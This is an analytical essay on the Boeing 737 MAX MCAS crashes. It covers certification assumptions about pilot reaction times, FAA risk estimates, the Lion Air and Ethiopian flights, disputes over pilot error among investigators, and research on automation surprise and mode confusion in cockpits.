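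To be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 crew in 100 will fail to recover, an experimenter would have to test about 300 crews without seeing a failure. For 1 in 10,000, the experimenter would need about 30,000 crews. Testing a handful of pilots in a simulator can expose a bad design, but it cannot show that crews recover reliably enough for the design to depend on them instead of a second sensor.

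The calculation uses a fixed chance of recovery, although the real chance depends on the crew's training, the other alarms and the aircraft's altitude. A false reading soon after takeoff, as in both crashes, leaves the crew less time to recover than one at cruising altitude.

### The same assumption after the first crash

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to operators of the MAX. It required pilots to carry out the existing runaway stabilizer procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command and they also saw any of nine signs, such as a stick shaker active on only one side or disagreement between the airspeed displays. They were to leave the cutout switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

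The directive improved on Boeing's original assessment by connecting the alerts with a procedure. But it still relied on pilots to pick out the right procedure quickly, and it did not name MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, called the directive clearly insufficient. In her view, the long list of signs did not point clearly enough to an MCAS failure, the cues were very different from those of an ordinary runaway, and the FAA should have required training.

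In December 2018 the FAA estimated the remaining danger with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which forecasts accidents from a known fault. The analysts assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Even so, they predicted that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its expected 30-year life. By the formula above, a forecast of 15 crashes with 1 crew in 100 failing implies that the analysts expected about 1,500 false activations. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the same activations would cause 150 crashes.

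The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's 99 percent figure a gross overestimate because a test pilot had responded slowly in 2012. A single test is weak evidence for any percentage, but the FAA had little support for its figure either, and by December 2018 two airline crews had faced the failure and one had crashed.

The forecast of 15 crashes can make the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying look worse than it was, since the agency expected a fix by July 2019 and never planned to leave MCAS unchanged for 30 years. A rough estimate of the risk before the fix is possible. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years amount to one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet reached 387 aircraft by March 2019, and seven months of flying by that many adds up to about 226 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes before the fix is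 therefore

226 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.02.

The case for keeping the MAX in the air depended almost entirely on the assumption that 99 percent of crews would respond correctly. Under that assumption, the chance of a crash before new software arrives is 2 percent, which a regulator might accept, although many passengers would not. If 1 crew in 10 fails, the chance rises to more than 20 percent. If half of them fail, the expected number of crashes is 1.2.

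Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, defended relying on pilots in an interview with the committee's staff. He said that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA counts on them to do certain things. A Boeing official had told the American Airlines pilots' union much the same in November 2018, adding, "rightly or wrongly, that was the design criteria".

### The defense that Boeing followed the guidance

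The NTSB agreed that Boeing's assumptions for the MAX were consistent with two federal regulations on control systems and with the FAA's flight test guide. The guide states that the pilot will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, and that such forces therefore do not last for any significant time. Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS after the Lion Air crash and reported no violations, and the FAA also found none in a review in early 2019. Aircraft designed under such guidance had flown for decades with very few fatal accidents.

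The defense is weaker for the work that should have supported the assumptions. The NTSB pointed out that FAA guidance lets manufacturers count on a correct pilot response partly because they also have to show that their controls and warnings minimize crew errors. The system safety regulation requires the analysis to consider the warnings a crew will receive, but Boeing's stabilizer assessment left out the alerts that a failed angle-of-attack sensor would cause. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing also did not assess MCAS under a newer rule on equipment that flight crews use. The FAA shares responsibility for these gaps because it accepted the assessment.

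The weakness of the guidance was also known 15 years before the FAA certified the MAX. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design, and it called for better ways to check assumptions about human responses.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA base pilot recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that allow for surprise and ordinary airline conditions. It also recommended that manufacturers justify the times they assume for each failure, and that test pilots wait that long before starting to recover. The panel's chairman went further in his covering letter, arguing that designers should remove hazards through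 design and rely as little as possible on pilots as the main protection.

### The dispute over the recertification tests

Boeing and the FAA had a chance to measure reaction times again while preparing the MAX's return to service, but Senate Commerce Committee staff alleged that they compromised the test by coaching the pilots. According to a whistleblower, two FAA pilots took part in an official simulator test of a runaway stabilizer caused by MCAS. Just before it began, Boeing officials urged them to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the electric trim switch. One pilot reacted in about four seconds and the other in about sixteen.

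A second FAA employee confirmed the details of the test and its results. The staff concluded that Boeing had improperly coached the pilots, and that officials of both organizations had decided in advance to confirm the four-second assumption. The evidence for coaching is stronger than the evidence for such a plan. The Transportation Department's lawyers stopped another employee, whom the staff believed to be the slower pilot, from answering questions about the test. The report also dates the test inconsistently, in one place to July 2019 and in another to more than a year after the second crash, which happened in March 2019. An August 2019 email about follow-up tests makes the July date more likely.

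If the coaching took place, it should have made the pilots faster, which makes the sixteen-second response more striking. The whistleblower, an FAA safety inspector, also tested three airline crews on an ordinary runaway in a simulator for the previous 737 generation, which does not have MCAS. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it. None met the four-second standard, but all three recovered. This small, informal trial suggests that a slow response to an ordinary runaway need not be fatal, but it does not show how crews would cope with repeated commands and several alarms.

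### What the FAA has done since

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. In the letter that accompanied them, the NTSB (2019) asked for a reply within 90 days. They cover three problems:

- **Existing assessments.** Boeing should reassess the MAX with every alert that a failure could set off, and improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed (A-19-10). Makers of other US-certified airliners should do the same (A-19-11), and the FAA should tell foreign regulators (A-19-12).
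- **Evidence about pilots.** The FAA should develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures (A-19-13). It should then write these methods into its rules and reconsider the assumptions that its guidance allows (A-19-14).
- **Help with diagnosis.** The FAA should set standards for cockpit tools that show a crew which failure matters most (A-19-15), and then require aircraft to have them (A-19-16).

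The FAA has acted most visibly on the MAX itself. It allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020, after ordering new MCAS software, revised procedures and additional pilot training. These changes match the second half of A-19-10. Whether the FAA has met the first half depends on how well it and Boeing tested pilots against the full set of alerts, so the allegation of coaching matters.

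Progress on the wider recommendations is harder to establish. The 2024 rule tightens the limits on failures and combinations of failures, but it does not provide the tested method for predicting crew responses that A-19-13 called for, and it sets no new reaction times. Congress took the lead on cockpit alerts with a December 2020 law that barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying new airliners without an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first. In December 2022 Congress exempted the two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add further safety features.

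## Three flights with the same failure and the dispute over pilot error

Three airline crews are known to have faced repeated false MCAS commands before regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. One crew landed safely, but the same aircraft crashed the next morning as Lion Air 610, with the same faulty sensor.

| | Lion Air 043, October 28, 2018 | Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Ethiopian 302, March 10, 2019 |
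|---|---|---|---|
| Left angle-of-attack reading | About 21° too high | About 21° too high | Up to 59° too high |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three | Two | Two |
| Official warning beforehand | None | None | FAA directive of November 2018 |
| Cutout switches | Used for the rest of the flight | Never used | Used 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, later reversed |
| Time in the air | About 1.5 hours | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |

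### Lion Air 043, the flight that landed

Speed and altitude faults had appeared on the captain's display on October 26. Engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on October 28 to fix them. The replacement had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test did not reveal, according to KNKT.

The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off for Jakarta that evening. The captain kept the nose at 15 degrees and left the thrust at its takeoff setting. He gave control to the first officer, compared the displays and concluded that his own was wrong. KNKT thought he may have handed over control before checking the displays because he knew about the earlier faults and the new sensor.

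The aircraft failed to climb properly three times as it accelerated and the crew retracted the flaps. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that it was diving. The captain told the first officer to retrim, but the nose dropped again when the first officer stopped trimming, and he said the column was "too heavy to hold back". The captain then turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, and the crew trimmed with the hand crank. Later, while working through the checklists, the captain switched the electric trim back on. The aircraft pitched down, so he switched the trim off again. In effect, he had tested the diagnosis while the aircraft was under control and he had time to reverse the step.

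Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that the off-duty pilot had told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. KNKT credits him with the warning about the dive but says the captain decided to cut the motor's power. In both accounts, the crew had a third person who could watch the flight path without having to fly, read checklists or use the radio.

The crew flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active, although the off-duty pilot had asked whether to turn back. The captain thought the aircraft was controllable and the weather good, and none of the three checklists he had completed required a landing at the nearest airport. Of the 30 flights with stick shaker activations that Boeing had on record across its models from 2001 to 2018, 21 returned, three diverted and only five continued, including this one.

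After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. He did not mention the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of those faults. In a separate report to the airline's safety department, he wrote that the speed trim system had run "to the wrong direction" and suggested that the speed difference was the reason. The department acknowledged this report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed. The next crew's cockpit recording contains no discussion of the problems in the maintenance log.

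### Lion Air 610

On the second flight, too, the stick shaker started at takeoff. About a minute after leaving the ground, the captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, but got no response. Two and a half minutes later he asked for the written checklist. The first officer could not find it at first, and took 72 seconds to start reading from the right page.

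By then the crew had stopped MCAS without knowing it. After its first command, the captain had asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS for more than two and a half minutes. The stabilizer still moved by itself in short bursts, probably because of the ordinary speed trim function, so the crew had no clear sign that extending the flaps had made a difference. Then the flaps came up again, with no discussion on the voice recorder. MCAS resumed ten seconds after the first officer began to read the checklist.

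In the next five minutes MCAS issued 21 commands, and the captain trimmed nose-up after every one. Meanwhile, the first officer answered the radio and read an airspeed checklist, which did not cover the trim. The controller gave him five headings to fly in just over two minutes. The captain also had a flight attendant fetch an engineer who was traveling as a passenger, and the recorder then picked up the captain asking someone to look at what had happened.

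The outcomes of the two Lion Air flights diverged when the captain handed control to the first officer, 66 seconds before the recording ended. In the exchange KNKT records, neither pilot mentioned the trim. MCAS then ran for eight seconds, and the first officer responded with one second of nose-up trim, whereas the captain had typically trimmed for three to seven seconds at a time. The captain was now on the radio, arranging a block of altitude clear of other traffic. The first officer told him twice that the aircraft was flying down, and he replied that it was OK. The first officer's short corrections could not offset the last full MCAS commands.

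### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew reached the cutout switches quickly. The timeline in the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), begins with normal readings from both vanes. Shortly after liftoff, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The stick shaker started, and then an anti-ice caution appeared.

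The captain lowered the nose and tried to engage the autopilot. It disconnected twice and engaged on the third attempt, about 1,000 feet above the ground. The lowest safe speed calculated from the false data was higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot pitched down to accelerate. After 32 seconds it disconnected with the aircraft descending at about 1,400 feet per minute. The flaps finished retracting four seconds later, and MCAS activated.

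The first MCAS command lasted nine seconds and moved the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled on the control column with about 90 pounds of force but trimmed nose-up for only two seconds. When MCAS activated again, he trimmed for nine seconds, which undid the second command but not the first. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. EAIB estimates that the crew used them about 38 seconds after the first command began. MCAS issued a third command five seconds later, but the stabilizer did not move.

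The crew now had only the hand crank, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units. At the rate of electric trim on Lion Air 610, about 0.2 units per second, returning it to where the autopilot had left it would have taken another

(4.6 − 2.3) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 12 seconds.

The crew had to pull back on the column continuously, with 80 to 110 pounds of force. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. About 70 seconds after they used the cutout switches, the first officer tried to trim by hand and reported within a few seconds that it was not working. The air loads on the stabilizer probably made the trim wheel too heavy to turn. Holding the column back adds to these loads, so relaxing their pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the aircraft would then have descended.

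High speed made both the column and the wheel harder to move. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust for most of the flight because the false reading had also kept the automatic throttle from switching to its climb setting. The aircraft passed its 340-knot limit, and an overspeed warning sounded until the end of the flight. The pilots mentioned the speed several times but did not reduce thrust.

About two and a half minutes after using the cutout switches, the crew apparently put them back to normal. The flight recorder did not log the switch positions, but it recorded the pilots' electric trim commands only when both switches were at normal. Those commands reappeared near the end. Five seconds after the last one, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. The aircraft pitched into a dive that the pilots could not recover from, and the recording ended 23 seconds after MCAS began this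 movement.

On Lion Air 043, the captain had also restored the electric trim and seen the nose drop, but he switched the trim off again in time. The Ethiopian crew was flying much further out of trim, at excessive speed, and was already pulling hard when MCAS activated again.

### One fault, many alerts

A single false reading reached several computers, and each produced its own warning. None of the warnings indicated the cause, and the aircraft had no working alert for disagreement between the two vanes. Several of the warnings normally call for different responses, and some of those responses are opposites.

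| Cue | Usual meaning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | The wing is close to a stall | Lower the nose |
| "Don't sink" call | The aircraft is losing height after takeoff | Raise the nose |
| Overspeed warning | The aircraft is too fast | Reduce thrust |
| Airspeed disagreement | At least one speed display is wrong | Set a standard pitch and thrust, then compare displays |
| Trim wheel turning without a command | The stabilizer is running away | Stop it with the cutout switches |

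On Lion Air 610, an automated voice called "air speed low" just as the controller told the crew their ground speed was 322 knots.

Pilots in this position have to decide whether they have several faults or one, and which warning to act on first. Each checklist also occupies a pilot who could be watching the flight path. Lion Air 610 is the clearest example, because the first officer was still reading about airspeed while the captain countered one trim command after another.

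The crew of the Ethiopian flight may have missed some alerts. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, which read out the aircraft's recorders, calculated that messages about airspeed and altitude disagreement appeared within seven seconds of the stick shaker. Neither pilot mentioned the messages, and BEA concluded that the pilots most probably never saw them. A pilot may see a message and say nothing, but the crew also never started the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which is consistent with BEA's conclusion.

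Evidence from other flights suggests that crews struggle with unfamiliar combinations of faults. For *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2005), Barbara Burian, Immanuel Barshi and Key Dismukes of NASA studied 107 voluntary incident reports. Crews handled 19 of 22 textbook emergencies well, but only 6 of 85 that did not match a standard checklist. Pilots choose which incidents to report, so these figures do not measure how often crews in general handle emergencies well.

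The crew of Lion Air 043, however, regained control despite the stick shaker, both disagreement messages and repeated MCAS commands. Multiple alerts therefore did not make the diagnosis impossible, at least for a crew with a third pilot and a captain who had found the reliable display.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud noise, and the reflex itself passes quickly. Surprise occurs when events do not match a person's expectations, and it can last until the person has a new explanation. A stick shaker at liftoff could cause both.

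Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots responded quickly and consistently to emergencies presented as they were in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from stalls with and without warning. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps when the stall surprised them. These experiments support the general claim that surprise harms performance, but neither reproduced an MCAS failure.

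There is less direct evidence from the three flights. The Lion Air 043 captain told investigators that he had felt panic and mental pressure, and that the noise of the stick shaker made communication difficult. BEA suggested that the Ethiopian captain's early attempts to engage the autopilot might be a sign of rapidly growing stress. BEA inferred this from his actions, and he may instead have hoped to reduce his workload.

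Startle is a poor explanation for the loss of control on Lion Air 610, which came more than ten minutes after the stick shaker started. By then the captain had been countering MCAS effectively for some time. Fatigue, workload and an incomplete handover explain it better, although nobody can say how much each contributed.

### The argument that the crews were a cause

Anyone who argues that crew error helped cause the crashes has to show that a working procedure existed, that a typical crew could recognize the need for it, and that the crew had time to carry it out.

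Lion Air 043 is strong evidence that a working procedure existed, since its crew used the cutout switches and hand crank to reach Jakarta. But the Ethiopian crew used the same switches and still crashed. The procedure worked if the pilots kept their speed under control and either trimmed the aircraft close to balance first or acted before it had gone far out of trim. The FAA noted in its directive that pilots *could* use electric trim to relieve the column forces before cutting it off, but did not require this step. A crew could therefore follow the required steps and still be unable to move the stabilizer.

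**A typical crew could recognize the need for the cutout switches.** Two of the three crews used them. The Ethiopian first officer, who had only about 300 hours of flying experience by BEA's count, suggested using them within 35 seconds of the first MCAS command. But he had been warned by the Lion Air 610 crash and the FAA directive that followed it. The Lion Air 610 pilots had no such warning and never identified a runaway stabilizer, although each had more than 5,000 hours.

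The Lion Air 610 crew may have been weaker than average. The first officer's training records, which KNKT reproduces, mention difficulty with manual flying in 2016 and a need for better situational awareness in 2018. The captain's include a 2018 remark about communication in emergencies. But both pilots had passed their checks and were qualified to fly. It is hard to know how unusual these remarks were without comparable records for other pilots.

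A calculation shows how much the argument would have to attribute to weak crews. If the FAA was right that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and if these three were the only crews to face the failure, the chance that two or more of them would fail was

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. If half of all crews fail, the chance is 1 in 2. Three flights cannot establish the true rate, and the calculation treats the crews as independent and equally prepared, which they were not. But it is much easier to explain two crashes by a task that ordinary crews often fail than by two rare lapses.

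Both crews had time to act, though the Ethiopian crew had less. The Lion Air 610 captain kept control for over five minutes after MCAS resumed, long enough to use the cutout switches if he had thought of them. The Ethiopian crew acted within 38 seconds, and another 12 seconds of trimming or an early reduction in thrust might have saved them. The pilots could have taken these actions, but it is a separate question whether it is reasonable to expect that of two people pulling hard on the column close to the ground.

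The pilot-error argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what could have prevented the crashes. The Ethiopian crew could probably have saved their flight by trimming and setting thrust differently, and the Lion Air 610 crew could probably have saved theirs by using the cutout switches. An MCAS that compared both vanes would also have prevented both crashes. A crash can have several causes in this sense, so showing that the crew could have avoided it does not show that the design was a lesser cause.

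### How the investigators divided

The Ethiopian bureau attributed the crash to MCAS alone. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the bureau's probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" due to a false angle-of-attack reading. AirInsight quotes the bureau's view that the repeated commands "made the aircraft uncontrollable". The bureau traced the false reading to electrical defects that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft.

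US and French investigators had taken part in the inquiry, and both objected. The bureau left the American comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. The NTSB accepted that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but rejected the idea that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It believed the crew could have recovered by using the procedures available at the time to manage the failure.

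In a second set of comments, the NTSB (2023) disputed the electrical explanation. It thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off, and complained that the Ethiopian bureau had left out evidence for this. BEA agreed, citing wind tunnel tests and modeling by the sensor's manufacturer. The disagreement matters for deciding what to repair, but less for judging MCAS, because bird strikes are a foreseeable hazard and a design that allows one to cause a loss of control is no safer than one that allows an electrical fault to do so.

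BEA concentrated on the minute or so before MCAS activated. It wanted the report to list five further contributing factors:

- The crew did not carry out the procedures for an approaching stall and unreliable airspeed.
- The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, contrary to the stall procedure.
- The crew used too little electric trim after the MCAS commands.
- The captain did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive.
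- The airline sent pilots information about MCAS only through a tablet system, which could not show whether they had understood it.

These criticisms have substance. Had the crew followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure, they would have disconnected the automatic throttle and, with the flaps still out, set the engines to 80 percent instead of about 94. The aircraft would then have been slower and easier to control when MCAS activated. But BEA also believed the crew never saw the message that should have led them to this procedure. If so, listing their failure to follow it describes the problem but does not explain it. Lion Air 610 also gives some reason for caution, because that crew started the unreliable-airspeed checklist and it kept the first officer busy while the real danger was in the trim.

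The Indonesian investigators took a broader approach than either side in the Ethiopian dispute. KNKT listed nine contributing factors:

1. Boeing's assumptions about pilot response followed industry guidance but proved wrong.
2. Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects, reliance on one sensor appeared acceptable.
3. The single-sensor design left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
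4. Manuals and training lacked guidance on MCAS.
5. The alert for disagreement between the vanes did not work.
6. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor.
7. The installation test in Denpasar did not catch the error, and investigators could not establish that engineers had done it properly.
8. The previous crew's log entry omitted the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer procedure.
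9. The accident crew did not manage the alerts, MCAS commands and radio calls effectively, because of the difficulty of the situation and weaknesses in flying, checklist use and communication that had appeared in training.

KNKT lists crew performance as one of nine factors, alongside the conditions that made the crew's task hard. It does not weigh the factors, so the list does not show which mattered most.

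### Judging a crew after a crash

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

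Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge one another. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to review cases in which the care was the same but the patient's injury was described as either temporary or permanent. When the description was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

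A timeline of the MAX crashes can lead readers to make the same mistake, because it labels each nose-down movement "MCAS". EAIB explains that the flight recorder captured no signal indicating MCAS activation, so investigators identified it afterwards from a set of conditions that included the flaps, the autopilot and the speed of the stabilizer. The pilots' only signs of MCAS were a turning trim wheel and a heavy control column, which they had to notice among many other cues.

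A good outcome can also distort how a crew is judged. The Lion Air 043 captain found a solution that the next crew missed, but he also flew for an hour and a half with the stick shaker active and left the two most useful clues out of the maintenance log. If his aircraft had crashed, investigators would probably have been much harder on those decisions. The Lion Air 610 captain's five minutes of successful trimming are easy to overlook because his aircraft did crash.

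Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with only limited control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

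The MAX pilots partly fit Elish's description, because they were the last people able to stop MCAS and knew less about it than those who designed and approved it. Some of the early reaction also fits. In May 2019 Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the failure. But most of the blame eventually went elsewhere. The Indonesian, Ethiopian and congressional investigations all found serious fault with the design or its approval, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability to the families of those killed on Ethiopian 302. Elish's concept describes a risk in how people assign responsibility, but it does not show that any particular criticism of a pilot is unfair.

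BEA and the NTSB could reply that investigators can examine a crew's performance without blaming the crew. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation, and EAIB cites that principle in its foreword. Pilots' actions are evidence about whether alerts, procedures and training work. If the Ethiopian crew did not notice the airspeed message, designers need to know why, and if the first officer was overwhelmed, airlines need to know whether his training or limited experience contributed. BEA asked for this kind of analysis and regretted that EAIB had removed passages showing the first officer's difficulties from the published cockpit transcript.

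The reply is sound, but it sets a standard that BEA's own list only partly meets. Four of its five factors state what the pilots did or failed to do, and only the one about the tablet system identifies something an airline could change. "The captain did not reduce thrust" is a useful finding when it leads to the question of why two pilots who had both noticed their speed did not change the thrust.

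## Automation surprise and mode confusion

The Lion Air crews saw their aircraft trim itself nose-down for no reason they knew of. This was an automation surprise. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) also used the term for automation that fails to act when the crew expects it to. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) gives the examples of an aircraft that flies past the point where it should have started descending and one that climbs through the altitude where it should have leveled off.

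Complex automation usually has several modes, such as climb, cruise and approach, and the same control can have different effects in each. Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, calls it a rich source of surprises, but mode confusion and surprise can each occur without the other. A driver may believe that cruise control is holding the car's speed when it is only on standby. He is already confused, but he is not surprised until the car slows on a hill. A pilot who mistypes a waypoint may be surprised when the aircraft turns, even though he knows which mode is active.

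Unlike a malfunction, an automation surprise can happen when everything works as designed, so an engineer who knew the design and its current inputs could have predicted the result. The distinction is less clear when working software acts on a false reading, as MCAS did. Landman (2017) points out that a surprise can also develop slowly and without any immediate threat, so it need not involve startle.

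### How a surprise develops

People who operate a machine rely on a simplified picture of how it works, which psychologists call a mental model. A useful model omits most details, but it causes problems when it omits one that matters.

The Boeing 737-300, from an earlier generation of the 737, had a problem of this kind. Pilots could program a descent into the flight management system, the computer that flies a planned route, and expect it to begin at the calculated point. But the aircraft would not descend below the altitude set on a separate panel. If the pilots programmed the descent correctly but forgot to lower that setting, the aircraft stayed at cruise altitude and lost speed.

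Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise operators when it acts without an immediately preceding command, the operators have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews generally discovered the problem from the aircraft's movement, not from the displays, and by then they might have little time left to correct it.

### What airline pilots knew about their automation

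*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. About two-thirds of the 135 who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent said it had modes and features they did not understand. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those who had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to respond, so the pilots' descriptions are more useful than the percentages. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded, most often one that occurred when a climb or descent was too steep for the aircraft to hold its speed.

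The researchers then built a simulated flight around such problems. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. During quiet periods, the experimenters asked each pilot what the automation would do next, or what the pilot would do in an emergency.

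Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any one routine task, such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. They did much worse on unusual tasks. When asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on, 16 said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake. They did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would otherwise push the levers forward again below 64 knots. Three of the 16 remembered this step when the experimenters asked about it directly. The other four pilots had named it at once, but one of them could not explain why it was necessary.

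Seven pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once it was following the radio beams to the runway. They would have to leave it if a controller ordered an urgent turn. The experimenters also cut off the beam that guides the descent, which removed some symbols from the display directly in front of the pilots. Missing symbols are easy to overlook, and some pilots took several minutes to notice.

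The participants were volunteers who flew one type of aircraft, and a pilot who leaves a step out of a spoken answer might still perform it on a runway. The study is therefore better evidence of what pilots knew than of how often they would crash. Most participants had flown the aircraft for hundreds of hours, which suggests that experience does not solve the problem.

In a later experiment, 20 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while equipment tracked their gaze (Mumaw, 2000). Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots often missed automatic mode changes and watched the basic flight instruments much more than the mode indications. That is a sensible way to fly, but it means pilots may miss a small text change that they need to see.

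### A survey that challenged the usual account

Automation surprises in ordinary flying are common and mostly harmless. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each had about three a year. Nine in ten of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged an aircraft.

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker (2017) used the same survey to examine why surprises happen. They preferred an account in which people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, and then revise that understanding. Surprise is then part of making sense of a complicated system. They challenged the view that pilots trust automation too much, stop checking it and so lose track of what it is doing. On their account, calling the pilot complacent does not explain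 the surprise.

De Boer and Dekker examined pilots' recollections of their most recent automation surprise. Of the 180 pilots who described one, 59 percent said their trust in the automation had not changed, but on De Boer and Dekker's reading, the overtrust account predicts a considerable drop. In 89 percent of cases, pilots said they had noticed the problem without help from an alert or a colleague. They blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of the events, far more often than they blamed excessive trust.

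The last result is the weakest support for their view. De Boer and Dekker interpreted "system malfunction" as a sign that the pilot had misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That may often be right, but it nearly reverses the pilots' answer, and they did not check any of the events. The captain of Lion Air 043 reported that the speed trim had run the wrong way. He could reasonably have chosen "system malfunction", and his aircraft did have a faulty sensor.

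The article's percentages use different totals. It gives excessive trust as 12 percent of the 315 reasons pilots gave, but malfunctions as a share of the 180 events. Counted the same way as malfunctions, excessive trust is 38 out of 180, or 21 percent. The article gives lack of knowledge as 19 percent without making clear which total it used. If it used events, pilots named excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

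The 89 percent figure also does not distinguish well between the two accounts. The survey includes only surprises that somebody noticed and remembered, and a pilot who had stopped checking can still be the one who eventually notices the problem. The survey shows that surprise is a routine part of flying automated aircraft and often leaves trust intact, but it cannot show how much overtrust contributes to the rare surprises that end in accidents.

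### A climb that did not stop

Rushby analyzes a case that Everett Palmer observed in a NASA study of 22 airline crews flying DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. A controller cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function meant to stop the climb there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began preparing to level off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and he remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

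In fact, altitude capture had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it on entering a temporary leveling-off mode. The captain then canceled that mode by changing the climb rate. A simplified state diagram shows how the autopilot differs from a pilot's likely model of it. The aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude in a "limited climb" but not in an "open climb".

```
MACHINE
open climb --arm--> limited climb --near--> leveling off --arrive--> hold
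    ^                                            |
    +-------------- new climb rate --------------+

PILOT'S MODEL
open climb --arm--> limited climb --arrive--> hold
```

In the pilot's model, a new climb rate changes only how fast the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet. The machine also behaves this way during a limited climb, so the pilot's simpler model works nearly all the time.

| Event | Machine's state | State in the pilot's model | Do they agree that the climb will stop? |
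|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture | Limited climb | Limited climb | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Leveling off | Limited climb | Yes |
| Pilot sets a new climb rate | Open climb | Limited climb | No |

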